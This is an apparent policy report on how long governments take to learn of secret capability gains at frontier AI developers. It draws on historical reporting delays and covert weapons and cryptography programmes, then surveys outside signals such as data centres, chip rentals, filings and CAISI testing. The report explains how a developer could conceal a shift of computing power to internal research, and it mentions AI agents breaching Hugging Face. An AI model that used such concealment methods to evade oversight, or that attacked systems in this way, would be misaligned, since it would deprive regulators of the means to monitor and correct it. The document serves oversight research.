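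Most companies evidently can meet a deadline, and they usually do. But two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when they arrived, so a report that missed the deadline usually missed it by a long way, which an average would not show. A government planning for AI should worry less about the typical report than about the one in eleven that took over six months. At a speed-up factor of 10, a delay that long would leave the government unaware of about five years of ordinary progress.

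Lateness also varied with the harm reported. At least 7 percent of death reports were late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. Manufacturers may give priority to the cases most likely to attract attention. If AI developers did the same, a capability gain that had hurt nobody would get low priority. However, 22.4 percent of reports on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of reports on low-risk ones.

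Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This concentration helps a regulator, which can focus on a few companies. But frontier AI has only a few companies, so if even one reported as late as those manufacturers did, officials could be late to learn about a large part of the field.

The study could not establish why reports were late. The researchers suspect that weak enforcement leads manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate delay, according to MedTech Dive. Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021, had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the agency, according to the same article. EU rules could serve as a model for a shorter deadline. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, lists EU limits for devices of 2, 10 or 15 days depending on severity, but doesn't show whether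 companies in Europe meet them.

These figures probably understate the total delay. They measure from the date the manufacturer says it learned of the event, so they leave out the time it took to notice, and a manufacturer could enter a later date than the true one. They also omit events that manufacturers never reported.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The five cases are well known because something went badly wrong, so their delays of two to 20 years are not typical. The device study partly corrects for that, and it suggests that a frontier developer with a clear duty to report would usually do so on time but occasionally be very late.

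The older hazards also grew slowly. PFOA has a half-life in human blood of more than four years, and the deaths from GM's switch accumulated over a decade. A regulator that learned of either hazard a year late lost a year of protection, which was serious, but the hazard itself had changed little. A capability gain, by contrast, can lead to further gains before officials learn of it. A 20-month reporting lag like GM's would hide about three years' worth of ordinary AI progress at METR's speed-up factor for Anthropic, and about 17 years' worth at a factor of 10.

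Stix and colleagues looked at seven other industries and judged that biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides were the most like AI, because harm from them can spread fast, widely and irreversibly. They compared the rules those industries have, but a company can break a well-designed rule for a very long time, as DuPont did.

AI regulators should have an easier job than NHTSA did in one respect. NHTSA received tens of thousands of complaints a year, while AI regulators oversee only a handful of developers, so a competent official could read every filing.

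Lawyers for injured people uncovered DuPont's data and GM's hidden design change, university researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing cars that anyone could buy, and a crash exposed Boeing's MCAS. An AI model used only inside its developer may not be discoverable in any of these ways. Governments would then have to rely on the company, its employees or their own inspectors.

NHTSA's settlement with GM was partly aimed at the company's habit of waiting to act until it was sure. For a year, GM had to give the agency a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, even if they had not reached a conclusion. GM also had to stop delaying recall decisions while it looked for the exact cause or a repair. With a similar list from an AI developer, officials would see open questions, such as whether a model had crossed a threshold, months before the company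 answered them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitors its industry more closely. Since the late 1970s, it has stationed its own inspectors at power plants, usually two to a site. The inspectors have offices there, can enter almost any area without an escort, and read the plant's internal log of problems every day. The operator must also telephone the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. An inspector who reads the log doesn't have to wait for the company to decide that an entry is reportable, a step that delayed disclosure by years at GM and DuPont.

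Resident inspectors can miss serious hazards. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site. They had seen signs of the leak, such as deposits of dried acid, but had not recognised what those signs meant. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could likewise shorten the recognition and reporting lags, but only if they understood the systems well enough to interpret what they saw.

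## How outsiders detected secret breakthroughs before AI

An American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test five days after the explosion. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a new kind of cryptography in the early 1970s, but the public didn't learn of it until the agency chose to reveal it in 1997. Nobody had a legal duty to report either secret, so outsiders had to detect it themselves or wait for it to be disclosed.

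Outsiders looking for secret breakthroughs have had four kinds of evidence. Physical traces are a programme's effects on its surroundings, such as fallout or a new power line. Absent publications are papers that an expert expected to see but didn't. Human sources include spies, defectors and employees who talk. Tests are examinations that outsiders carry out on a technology or the place that makes it, such as a factory inspection.

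### Fission and the missing papers

In December 1938 scientists found that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject. A French team doubted that everyone would comply and published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

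Physicists' second attempt to restrict publication of fission research succeeded, without the US government's involvement. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result without realising it was the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on the subject.

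The censorship kept valuable facts from other countries. Enrico Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, but withheld the measurement. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

Anyone could see that American physicists were keeping something secret. *Time* magazine reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, now appeared once a month instead of twice.

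In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. The paper drew no American response, which the bookseller Ptak says helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a secret project. Flerov kept looking for uranium research while serving in the army. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that foreign governments had classified the work and were building a bomb, and he wrote to several scientists and leaders in 1941 and 1942. By the time he wrote to Stalin in 1942, journals in Britain, Germany and the United States had published nothing on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library.

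Flerov was right, but spies had already given Moscow far more information. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that a British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent's copy of the committee's report reached Moscow that October, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected disinformation because the material seemed too good. The German army was also advancing on Moscow, and nobody acted on the report.

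On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, first saw the British report a month or two later and wrote that very good physicists had clearly produced it. The Soviet government had held the report for about a year before he could judge it.

It is unclear how much Flerov's letter contributed to Stalin's order. Holloway gives more weight to separate intelligence about German work on a bomb, while the Wilson Center credits both Stalin's own scientists and intelligence on the British and American project. Outsiders could infer little more from the missing papers than that a project existed, while spies supplied quantities and designs.

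Shortly before the first American test in July 1945, Soviet spies reported that it was coming and that the device would use plutonium. But Holloway believes the bombing of Hiroshima surprised Stalin, and has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan. Stalin knew the bomb existed and roughly what it could do, but apparently not how the Americans would use it.

### The first Soviet bomb

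After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb his country's highest priority. More than 600,000 people were working on it by 1951, many of them mining uranium. The US government knew about the effort but badly misjudged its progress. In July 1948 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was remotely possible.

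American intelligence had evidence that could have corrected this. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, intercepted letters had shown by March 1947 that German uranium specialists were near Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents adds that agents obtained details of a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to extract uranium metal from ore. The CIA office that wrote the estimates did not take the calcium into account. Its analysts were preoccupied with broader Soviet intentions, and nuclear work had become a marginal part of their job.

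The Soviet Union tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The United States took 24 days to be sure of it.

| Date in 1949 | Event | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A plane flying from Japan to Alaska collects radioactive particles on its filters | 5 |
| 9 September | The CIA's director reports abnormal radioactivity to Truman, according to Foreign Policy | 11 |
| 20 September | Senior scientists endorse the Air Force's conclusion that a bomb caused it | 22 |
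| 22 September | The Air Force's chief of staff informs the secretary of defence | 24 |
| 23 September | Truman announces the test | 25 |

Most of the delay came after the plane had collected the evidence. The Air Force's detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes, so officials had good reason to check this one. They sent up more planes, had two laboratories analyse the particles, and consulted the British. This comprehension lag lasted 19 days, nearly four times as long as it had taken to find the dust.

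Part of the government was still uninformed when the scientists endorsed the finding on 20 September. That day, the CIA's estimating office produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The United States was also lucky with its timing. The Army gave its air arm the job of detecting foreign tests only in September 1947, and the surveillance network was not operating routinely until spring 1949. If the Soviet project had produced a bomb in 1947, as Kurchatov originally promised, the Americans would probably have had no planes looking for the fallout. According to the History News Network, the Soviets did not know that the Americans could detect a test, so they had little reason to disguise one.

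American officials could not tell from the explosion how many bombs the Soviets could make or deliver. In October the Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the northwestern United States with atomic weapons, though the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. American intelligence, which had expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came, now overestimated what the Soviets could do with it.

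### Large programmes that looked ordinary

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a huge programme to develop them. The National Security Archive says that Biopreparat, the research organisation at its centre, grew from the mid-1970s under the pretence of doing civilian work. It probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Much of its equipment would have looked normal in a drug company, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons.

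The clearest outside sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The CIA blamed biological weapons research, and the Soviet government denied it. According to The Spectator (1993), Western governments had suspected such research for years but got confirmation only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989. Pasechnik could describe the programme's purpose and scale, including work on genetically engineered germs, which the outbreak alone could not have revealed. By then the programme had been running for about 15 years, ten of them after the outbreak.

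Iraq hid a programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that international inspectors were already visiting. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. In 1982 Iraqi scientists began working on an electromagnetic method, in which a magnet bends the paths of lighter and heavier atoms by different amounts. American scientists had used this method during the Second World War, and Iraq could start from their unclassified data.

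*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, gives an insider's account of how UN inspections uncovered the weapons work after the 1991 Gulf War. The wider nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected two reactors at Tuwaitha, where Iraq built its first separators, but these inspections covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did.

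Iraq also bought parts in ways that looked harmless. It ordered the large iron cores for its magnets from Europe in rough form, then machined them at home. Any research laboratory could buy many of the other components.

Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, was hard to hide because it had a 175-megawatt electrical substation and a building designed for 70 separators. Western intelligence noticed the site but took it for a possible centrifuge or missile plant. During the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment. The Americans realized from this that the site was important, but they still didn't know what it was for.

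The first UN team visited in May 1991 and ruled out both earlier explanations. Around the same time, an Iraqi defector described working as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project, which helped explain the power supply at Tarmiya. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying off the equipment. Iraq then declared its enrichment work. In September inspectors found design calculations for a bomb, although Iraq had denied having any such plans.

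Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation "a major prewar intelligence error". The Los Angeles Times (1991) explained that the nuclear powers had been watching for advanced enrichment methods while Iraq used the oldest one. Gsponer (2001), an outsider, writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation. Iraqi officials said the work began three years after that, and Gsponer did not write a report on it until 1995, so his claim is weak evidence that governments had a usable warning.

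### Ideas that left no trace

Until 1970, cryptographers assumed that two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. James Ellis of GCHQ realised that they might not, if the recipient took part in the encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls thinking of the question in bed one night and proving within minutes that such a method was theoretically possible. The method is now called public-key cryptography and protects much of the internet.

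Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into a coded message C:

C = M^N (mod N)

"Mod N" means the remainder after division by N. An eavesdropper who knows N and C cannot recover the message without working out P and Q, which is extremely hard when the primes are large.

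Outsiders never detected any of this work, but they did reinvent it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman openly proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method very close to Cocks's in April 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Diffie and Hellman had not known of the earlier work. GCHQ remained silent for another 20 years. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died.

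IBM's secret discovery is a closer parallel to a capability gain at an AI developer, because IBM is a private company. In the early 1970s, an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. By 1974, the team knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

The attack compares two messages instead of studying one. DES combines parts of a message m with a secret key k using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1. For two messages, the key cancels out:

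(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

An attacker who doesn't know the key can therefore follow the difference between the messages into the next step, where DES looks up replacement values in tables. Some differences come out of the tables more often than they would by chance. By encrypting an enormous number of chosen pairs of messages, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of IBM's design team, explains that the team chose the cipher's tables to make it harder to attack with differential cryptanalysis, by making the patterns that this method exploits rare. IBM published the cipher but withheld the reasons for its design after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), because they would have revealed the attack to other countries. Outsiders noticed the omission,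 but many wrongly suspected that IBM was hiding a weakness in DES rather than the source of its strength.

The published cipher contained evidence of the secret, and outside researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables alone. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) made the attack public. It was faster than trying every key on any version of DES with up to 15 rounds of scrambling, one fewer than the real cipher has. Their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), reports that almost any structural change makes DES much weaker. With hindsight, this looks like the work of designers who knew about the attack, but outsiders could recognise that only after inventing the attack themselves.

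Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about IBM's earlier knowledge only after they had published their own findings. By their count, the IBM team had kept silent for 18 years. The NSA knew for at least most of that time, so the US government learned of it with little or no delay. A company can evidently inform one government while leaving all other governments and the public unaware for well over a decade.

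### What made some secrets easier to detect

| Secret | Began | How outsiders learned of it | When they understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible | July 1941 | A spy's copy of the report | Autumn 1942 | About 15 months |
| First Soviet nuclear test | 29 August 1949 | Fallout | 22 September 1949 | 24 days |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | A defector and inspections | Mid-1991 | About 9 years |
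| Biopreparat | Mid-1970s | A defector | Late 1989 | About 15 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | By 1974 | Rediscovery in 1990, then IBM's admission | About 1992 | About 18 years |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | GCHQ's own disclosure | December 1997 | Almost 28 years |

The two ideas stayed secret longest and the explosion was detected fastest, which is consistent with physical traces making a secret harder to keep. But Iraq's programme and Biopreparat were enormous and still stayed hidden for years. A fermenter or an electrical substation could belong to almost any industry, whereas fallout has few innocent explanations once a laboratory has analysed it. The Americans had also built a system specifically to look for fallout.

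Size may have mattered more because of the number of people involved. Defectors were crucial in exposing both Biopreparat and Iraq's enrichment work. When one person can make a discovery alone and a few colleagues can develop it, a government has far fewer potential informants.

An absent publication is informative only to someone who had good reason to expect it. Suppose an expert would normally expect λ papers on a subject in a given period, and that the papers appear independently. Then:

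chance of seeing none, if nobody is hiding anything = e^(−λ)

If an expert expects three papers, the chance of seeing none without suppression is only about 5 percent. Silence is then about 20 times as likely if someone is suppressing the papers. If the expert expects an average of only 0.1 papers, silence is about 90 percent likely even without suppression, so it is almost no evidence of it. Flerov could interpret the silence on fission because he worked in the field and knew how often papers had appeared before the war. Nobody expected GCHQ to publish its research, so outsiders could learn nothing from its silence.

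Even an expert can mistake the reason for a silence. After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists withheld work of military interest whether or not it concerned a bomb. The American silence was stronger evidence of a bomb project because it began while the United States was still at peace. Cryptographers who noticed IBM's silence about DES had good reason to be suspicious, but most of them misjudged the reason for it.

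In several cases a government had a useful sign and misread it. Beria distrusted a genuine report, the CIA's estimators overlooked the calcium, and Western analysts saw the plant at Tarmiya but had ruled out the method it used. More information of the same kind might not have helped them much. They needed someone who knew the technology well enough to interpret what they already had, as Kurchatov did once he saw the British report. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the CIA suspected the right cause but could not prove it for a decade.

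All six secrets in the table eventually came out, so it probably understates the typical delay. If GCHQ had destroyed its papers instead of releasing them, historians might still credit public-key cryptography entirely to the Americans who reinvented it. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that IBM's team had known about, and he refused to say.

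## What can be observed of a frontier developer from outside

A frontier developer leaves more public traces than GCHQ's cryptographers did. Its chips fill large buildings, its suppliers report their sales to investors, and one developer, Anthropic, now publishes its own accounts. Most of these traces show how much hardware a company can use, so a capability gain from better software on the same hardware may leave almost no public trace.

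### Buildings and power

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts find sites through news reports, satellite images and local permits. They can tell a data centre from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They then count and measure the cooling units, which lets them estimate how much electricity the computers inside can draw:

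computers' power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the estimate based on seven cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

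This method gives officials plenty of warning of new hardware. The largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and free satellite images show the land being cleared at the start. But on 3 December 2026 the database covered only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power (90 percent confidence interval, 30 to 79 percent). Analysts can miss small sites, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. A government might fill some gaps with private data. The firm SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

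Even a complete map would not show what the computers are doing. Epoch AI often cannot tell which developer uses a site, or how much of it. An electricity company's meters provide data much faster than a satellite, but chips draw broadly similar power whether they serve customers or run experiments. The daily pattern might differ a little, because customer demand rises and falls while a long training run continues through the night. A utility would have to know a lot about the site's tenants to interpret that difference.

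### Chips and company accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so records of who owns chips don't show what either company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Epoch AI published these figures on 9 September 2026, 252 days after the date they describe.

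Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on company disclosures and leaks. OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI gave its investors an estimate of Anthropic's capacity. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but press reports put Anthropic's spending on cloud computing that year at 42 percent of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference.

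The most useful figure for a government worried about AI research automation would be the share of computing power that a developer devotes to research. Here too, outsiders depend on press reports. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for customers. These figures are yearly totals, so a sudden change in December would barely affect them.

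Company filings can be much quicker. On 20 May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed that month to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. In the same passage, SpaceX disclosed that it was training a model called Grok 5, and where. Officials could have read about the deal within three weeks of its signing, but only because SpaceX happened to be going public. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of much bigger totals.

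Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before its first public share sale, appeared on 26 October. Its financial figures ran only to 30 June, so the newest were 118 days old (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft in June. That federal agency could therefore study the company's finances months before the public could, though its job was to protect investors.

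An amended filing added third-quarter figures by 3 November, 34 days after the quarter ended. With the same reporting delay, investors would learn of a change in the accounts 34 to 125 days after it happened, depending on when in the quarter it fell. If AI progress were 10 times faster than usual, that would be long enough for 11 months to 3.4 years of ordinary progress.

An official could learn from Anthropic's S-1 filing what the company is trying to do, but not how close it is to doing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI ("closing the loop"), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Even the hardware totals are open to interpretation. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567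 billion on compute*, gives the lower figure in the title.

### Staff, papers and releases

Anyone can follow a developer's hiring almost in real time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one count, Epoch AI found 21 openings at OpenAI related to custom chips and none at Anthropic, which had no chip design effort at the time. Postings are good evidence of that kind of strategy, but they are poor evidence of a capability gain because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A developer might also stop advertising for researchers either because it had automated its research or because it was short of money. When a well-known researcher announces a departure, it becomes public within days, but outsiders can rarely check the reason.

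A halt in publication takes longer to recognise, because an observer can infer little until several expected papers have failed to appear. That takes about three months for a team that normally publishes monthly. It takes longer for most teams at frontier developers, which publish less often because the developers already keep many of their methods private.

Releases are public on the day they happen, and several in quick succession may mean that a company is improving its models faster. But a company can also speed up releases because a competitor has forced it to, or because it has divided one improvement among several products. Slower releases are just as ambiguous, since a developer may hold back a model because it is so capable. If officials treated both faster and slower releases as warnings, they would be on alert all the time.

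### Results a company chooses to show

OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both from autumn 2026, were the clearest outside evidence yet of what unreleased models could do. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it, so it is far better evidence than an executive's boast or a staff survey.

Governments learned of these abilities because the companies decided to publish. If OpenAI had kept the manuscripts private, its buildings, chip rentals and job postings would have looked the same. The publication date also doesn't show when the model first became able to do the work, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the gain went unseen.

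Companies have good reasons to publicize mathematical results, because a famous proof wins prestige and reveals little to competitors. They have an incentive to conceal a new method of training models or a way to break into a power company's network. Published results therefore establish a minimum level of capability, and they come from the fields where a company has least to lose by being open.

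### Security and share trading

An outsider occasionally observes an unreleased model by being its target. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recognised the work of AI agents in July 2026 but could not identify the model behind them. A victim may learn within days that somebody has a capable model without knowing whose it is.

A developer might also tighten its security after a breakthrough, for example by moving a team to a locked floor. Contractors and visitors could notice that within weeks. But since the break-ins of 2026, every developer has had another reason to tighten its security.

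Share prices respond fastest. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. Employees who knew of a large unannounced capability gain might keep their shares, hoping the price would rise. But employees may sell for personal reasons, such as buying a house, and trading on secret company information is generally illegal. Two weeks of trading is also too short to show what normal selling looks like.

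Investors probably follow a developer's public models more closely than its unreleased ones. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth disappointed in October, the company's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's public models had been through a difficult period.

### The same chips doing different work

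Better software lets each chip do more work, but satellite images don't show this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as before, a gain that an observer counting only chips would have missed.

A hypothetical developer has OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 and the same even split between research and customers. If it moved a third of the total, equivalent to about 580,000 H100 chips, from customers to research, research would have two-thirds more computing power and customers would have two-thirds less. By Greenblatt's equation, the additional experiments alone would make software progress about 26 percent faster. The company could gain more by using some of the chips to run AI researchers.

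| Observer | When it could notice | What it would see |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Within hours, if service suffers | Slow answers, tighter limits or higher prices |
| Cloud provider | Perhaps within days | Different traffic between the chips |
| Investors | 34 to 125 days later, at the pace of Anthropic's third-quarter figures | Lower costs for serving customers and higher research costs, if the accounts separate them |
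| Epoch AI's estimates of chip use | Eight months or more after the end of the year | A larger research share, if someone discloses it |
| Satellite analysts | Never | The same buildings, fans and substations |

Customers would be by far the quickest to notice a developer moving chips away from serving them, but only if the service got worse. If the developer had just found a way to serve three times as many customers with each chip, it could move chips without making the service worse, so the capability gain itself would hide the change. At the recent rate of improvement, the industry would take about 23 months to make each unit of computing power three times as productive, or about 10 weeks at 10 times that rate.

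Growth can also hide the move. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A company growing that fast adds a third of its existing capacity in about 11 weeks. If it gave all the new chips to research, it would have as much research computing power as in the example without taking any from customers. Customers might notice that the service had stopped improving, but they would have little reason to report that to the government.

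The developer's employees would know at once, but of the outsiders in the table, only the cloud provider could notice within days, regardless of whether customers suffered. The provider has no general duty to tell a government what it sees, and it may have promised the developer confidentiality.

### False alarms

Financial figures can also suggest a breakthrough that has not happened. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power rose from 48 to 58 percent of its revenue. An official could have read this as a secret shift of computing power from customers to research. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) attributes the rise to short-term contracts, which supplied about half of Anthropic's computing power that quarter and cost significantly more than long-term ones.

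In the same quarter, Anthropic's staff costs fell from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion. The filing attributes the fall to the timing of share awards, but outsiders could mistake it for a sign that AI was replacing researchers. Job advertisements can mislead in the same way. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for specialists in catastrophic harms, and the company said it regularly hires such people to test its models. Construction can also stop and start for ordinary reasons. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of a Wisconsin data centre in January 2025, and outsiders could not tell from the pause alone whether anyone had found a way to need fewer chips.

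Nobody appears to have measured how often outward signs of a capability gain are false alarms, but an example with invented numbers shows the scale of the problem. Suppose officials watch 10 signs at each of five developers, each sign gives a false alarm once every two years on average, and one real breakthrough happens every two years and always triggers an alarm. Officials would then get about 50 false alarms for every real breakthrough.

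| Signs that must appear in the same month | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 2 percent |
| Two | 4 | 12 percent |
| Three | 0.4 | 54 percent |

Waiting for several signs at once reduces false alarms much less in practice than in theory, because false alarms tend to come together. A company that has just raised money will rent chips, build and hire in the same few months. A pure software gain might trigger only one sign, so the stricter rule would miss the case that worries governments most. The US Air Force had 111 false alerts before it detected the Soviet bomb, and it could settle the question by testing dust in a laboratory. An official who sees something odd in a company's accounts has no equivalent test and would have to ask the company.

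### Proposals for stronger observation

The United States briefly required disclosure of some of the missing information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. AI Frontiers has since called for requiring companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use them.

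The America First Policy Institute suggests a monthly figure for the computing power devoted to unreleased models, which would work better in the example above. Officials could see from that one figure that internal research had jumped from 50 to 83 percent of the developer's computing power. The company could misreport it, but officials could compare the company's total with suppliers' filings and satellite estimates. Outside signs are more useful for checking a company's report than for alerting officials to a sudden gain.

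A second proposal, which the Commerce Department published in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not completed that rule either when the administration changed a year later. Because it applied only to foreign customers, it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic. Legislators could extend it to domestic developers, which would bring in both companies because cloud providers own virtually all the chips they use. The extended rule would still not cover Google or Meta, which own their chips, and it could become less useful for monitoring Anthropic, which plans its own data centres.

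The most ambitious idea is to verify what the chips compute. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically record a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector could later check that the training runs a developer had declared would produce those fingerprints. This remains a research proposal, meant to catch large undeclared training runs. It would help less with detecting AI research automation, because an AI agent designing experiments and a chatbot answering a customer both use a model that has already been trained. The chips do the same kind of calculation in each case, and only the developer's own records would show who sent the request.

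## Government testing, staff and early access to models

The US government's main office for testing frontier models has a budget of $10 million a year. Anthropic took in that much in less than two hours in the second quarter of 2026. The awareness delay ends only when someone able to judge a capability gain has explained it to a responsible official, and a small office may be slow to do that.

Interpreting a model's test scores takes expertise. On a set of Anthropic's own research problems, Model 2 solved 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent. An emergency planner who read those scores in a filing might see a modest improvement. A specialist would ask how hard the remaining problems were and how much computing power each model had used, and might want to test the new model before telling anyone senior what the scores meant.

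### The offices that would have to judge the news

The office with the $10 million budget is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent institute, NIST, describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with few or no safeguards, so its staff can measure everything the model can do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which are classified. By May, CAISI had tested some of the most advanced models that were still unreleased, so part of the US government has sometimes known about a model before the public did.

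CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, one director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since then. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could shorten the comprehension lag, because findings would reach people with authority sooner. Critics fear that those people could also alter or mute the findings to please the industry, in which case the reports could mislead whoever acted on them.

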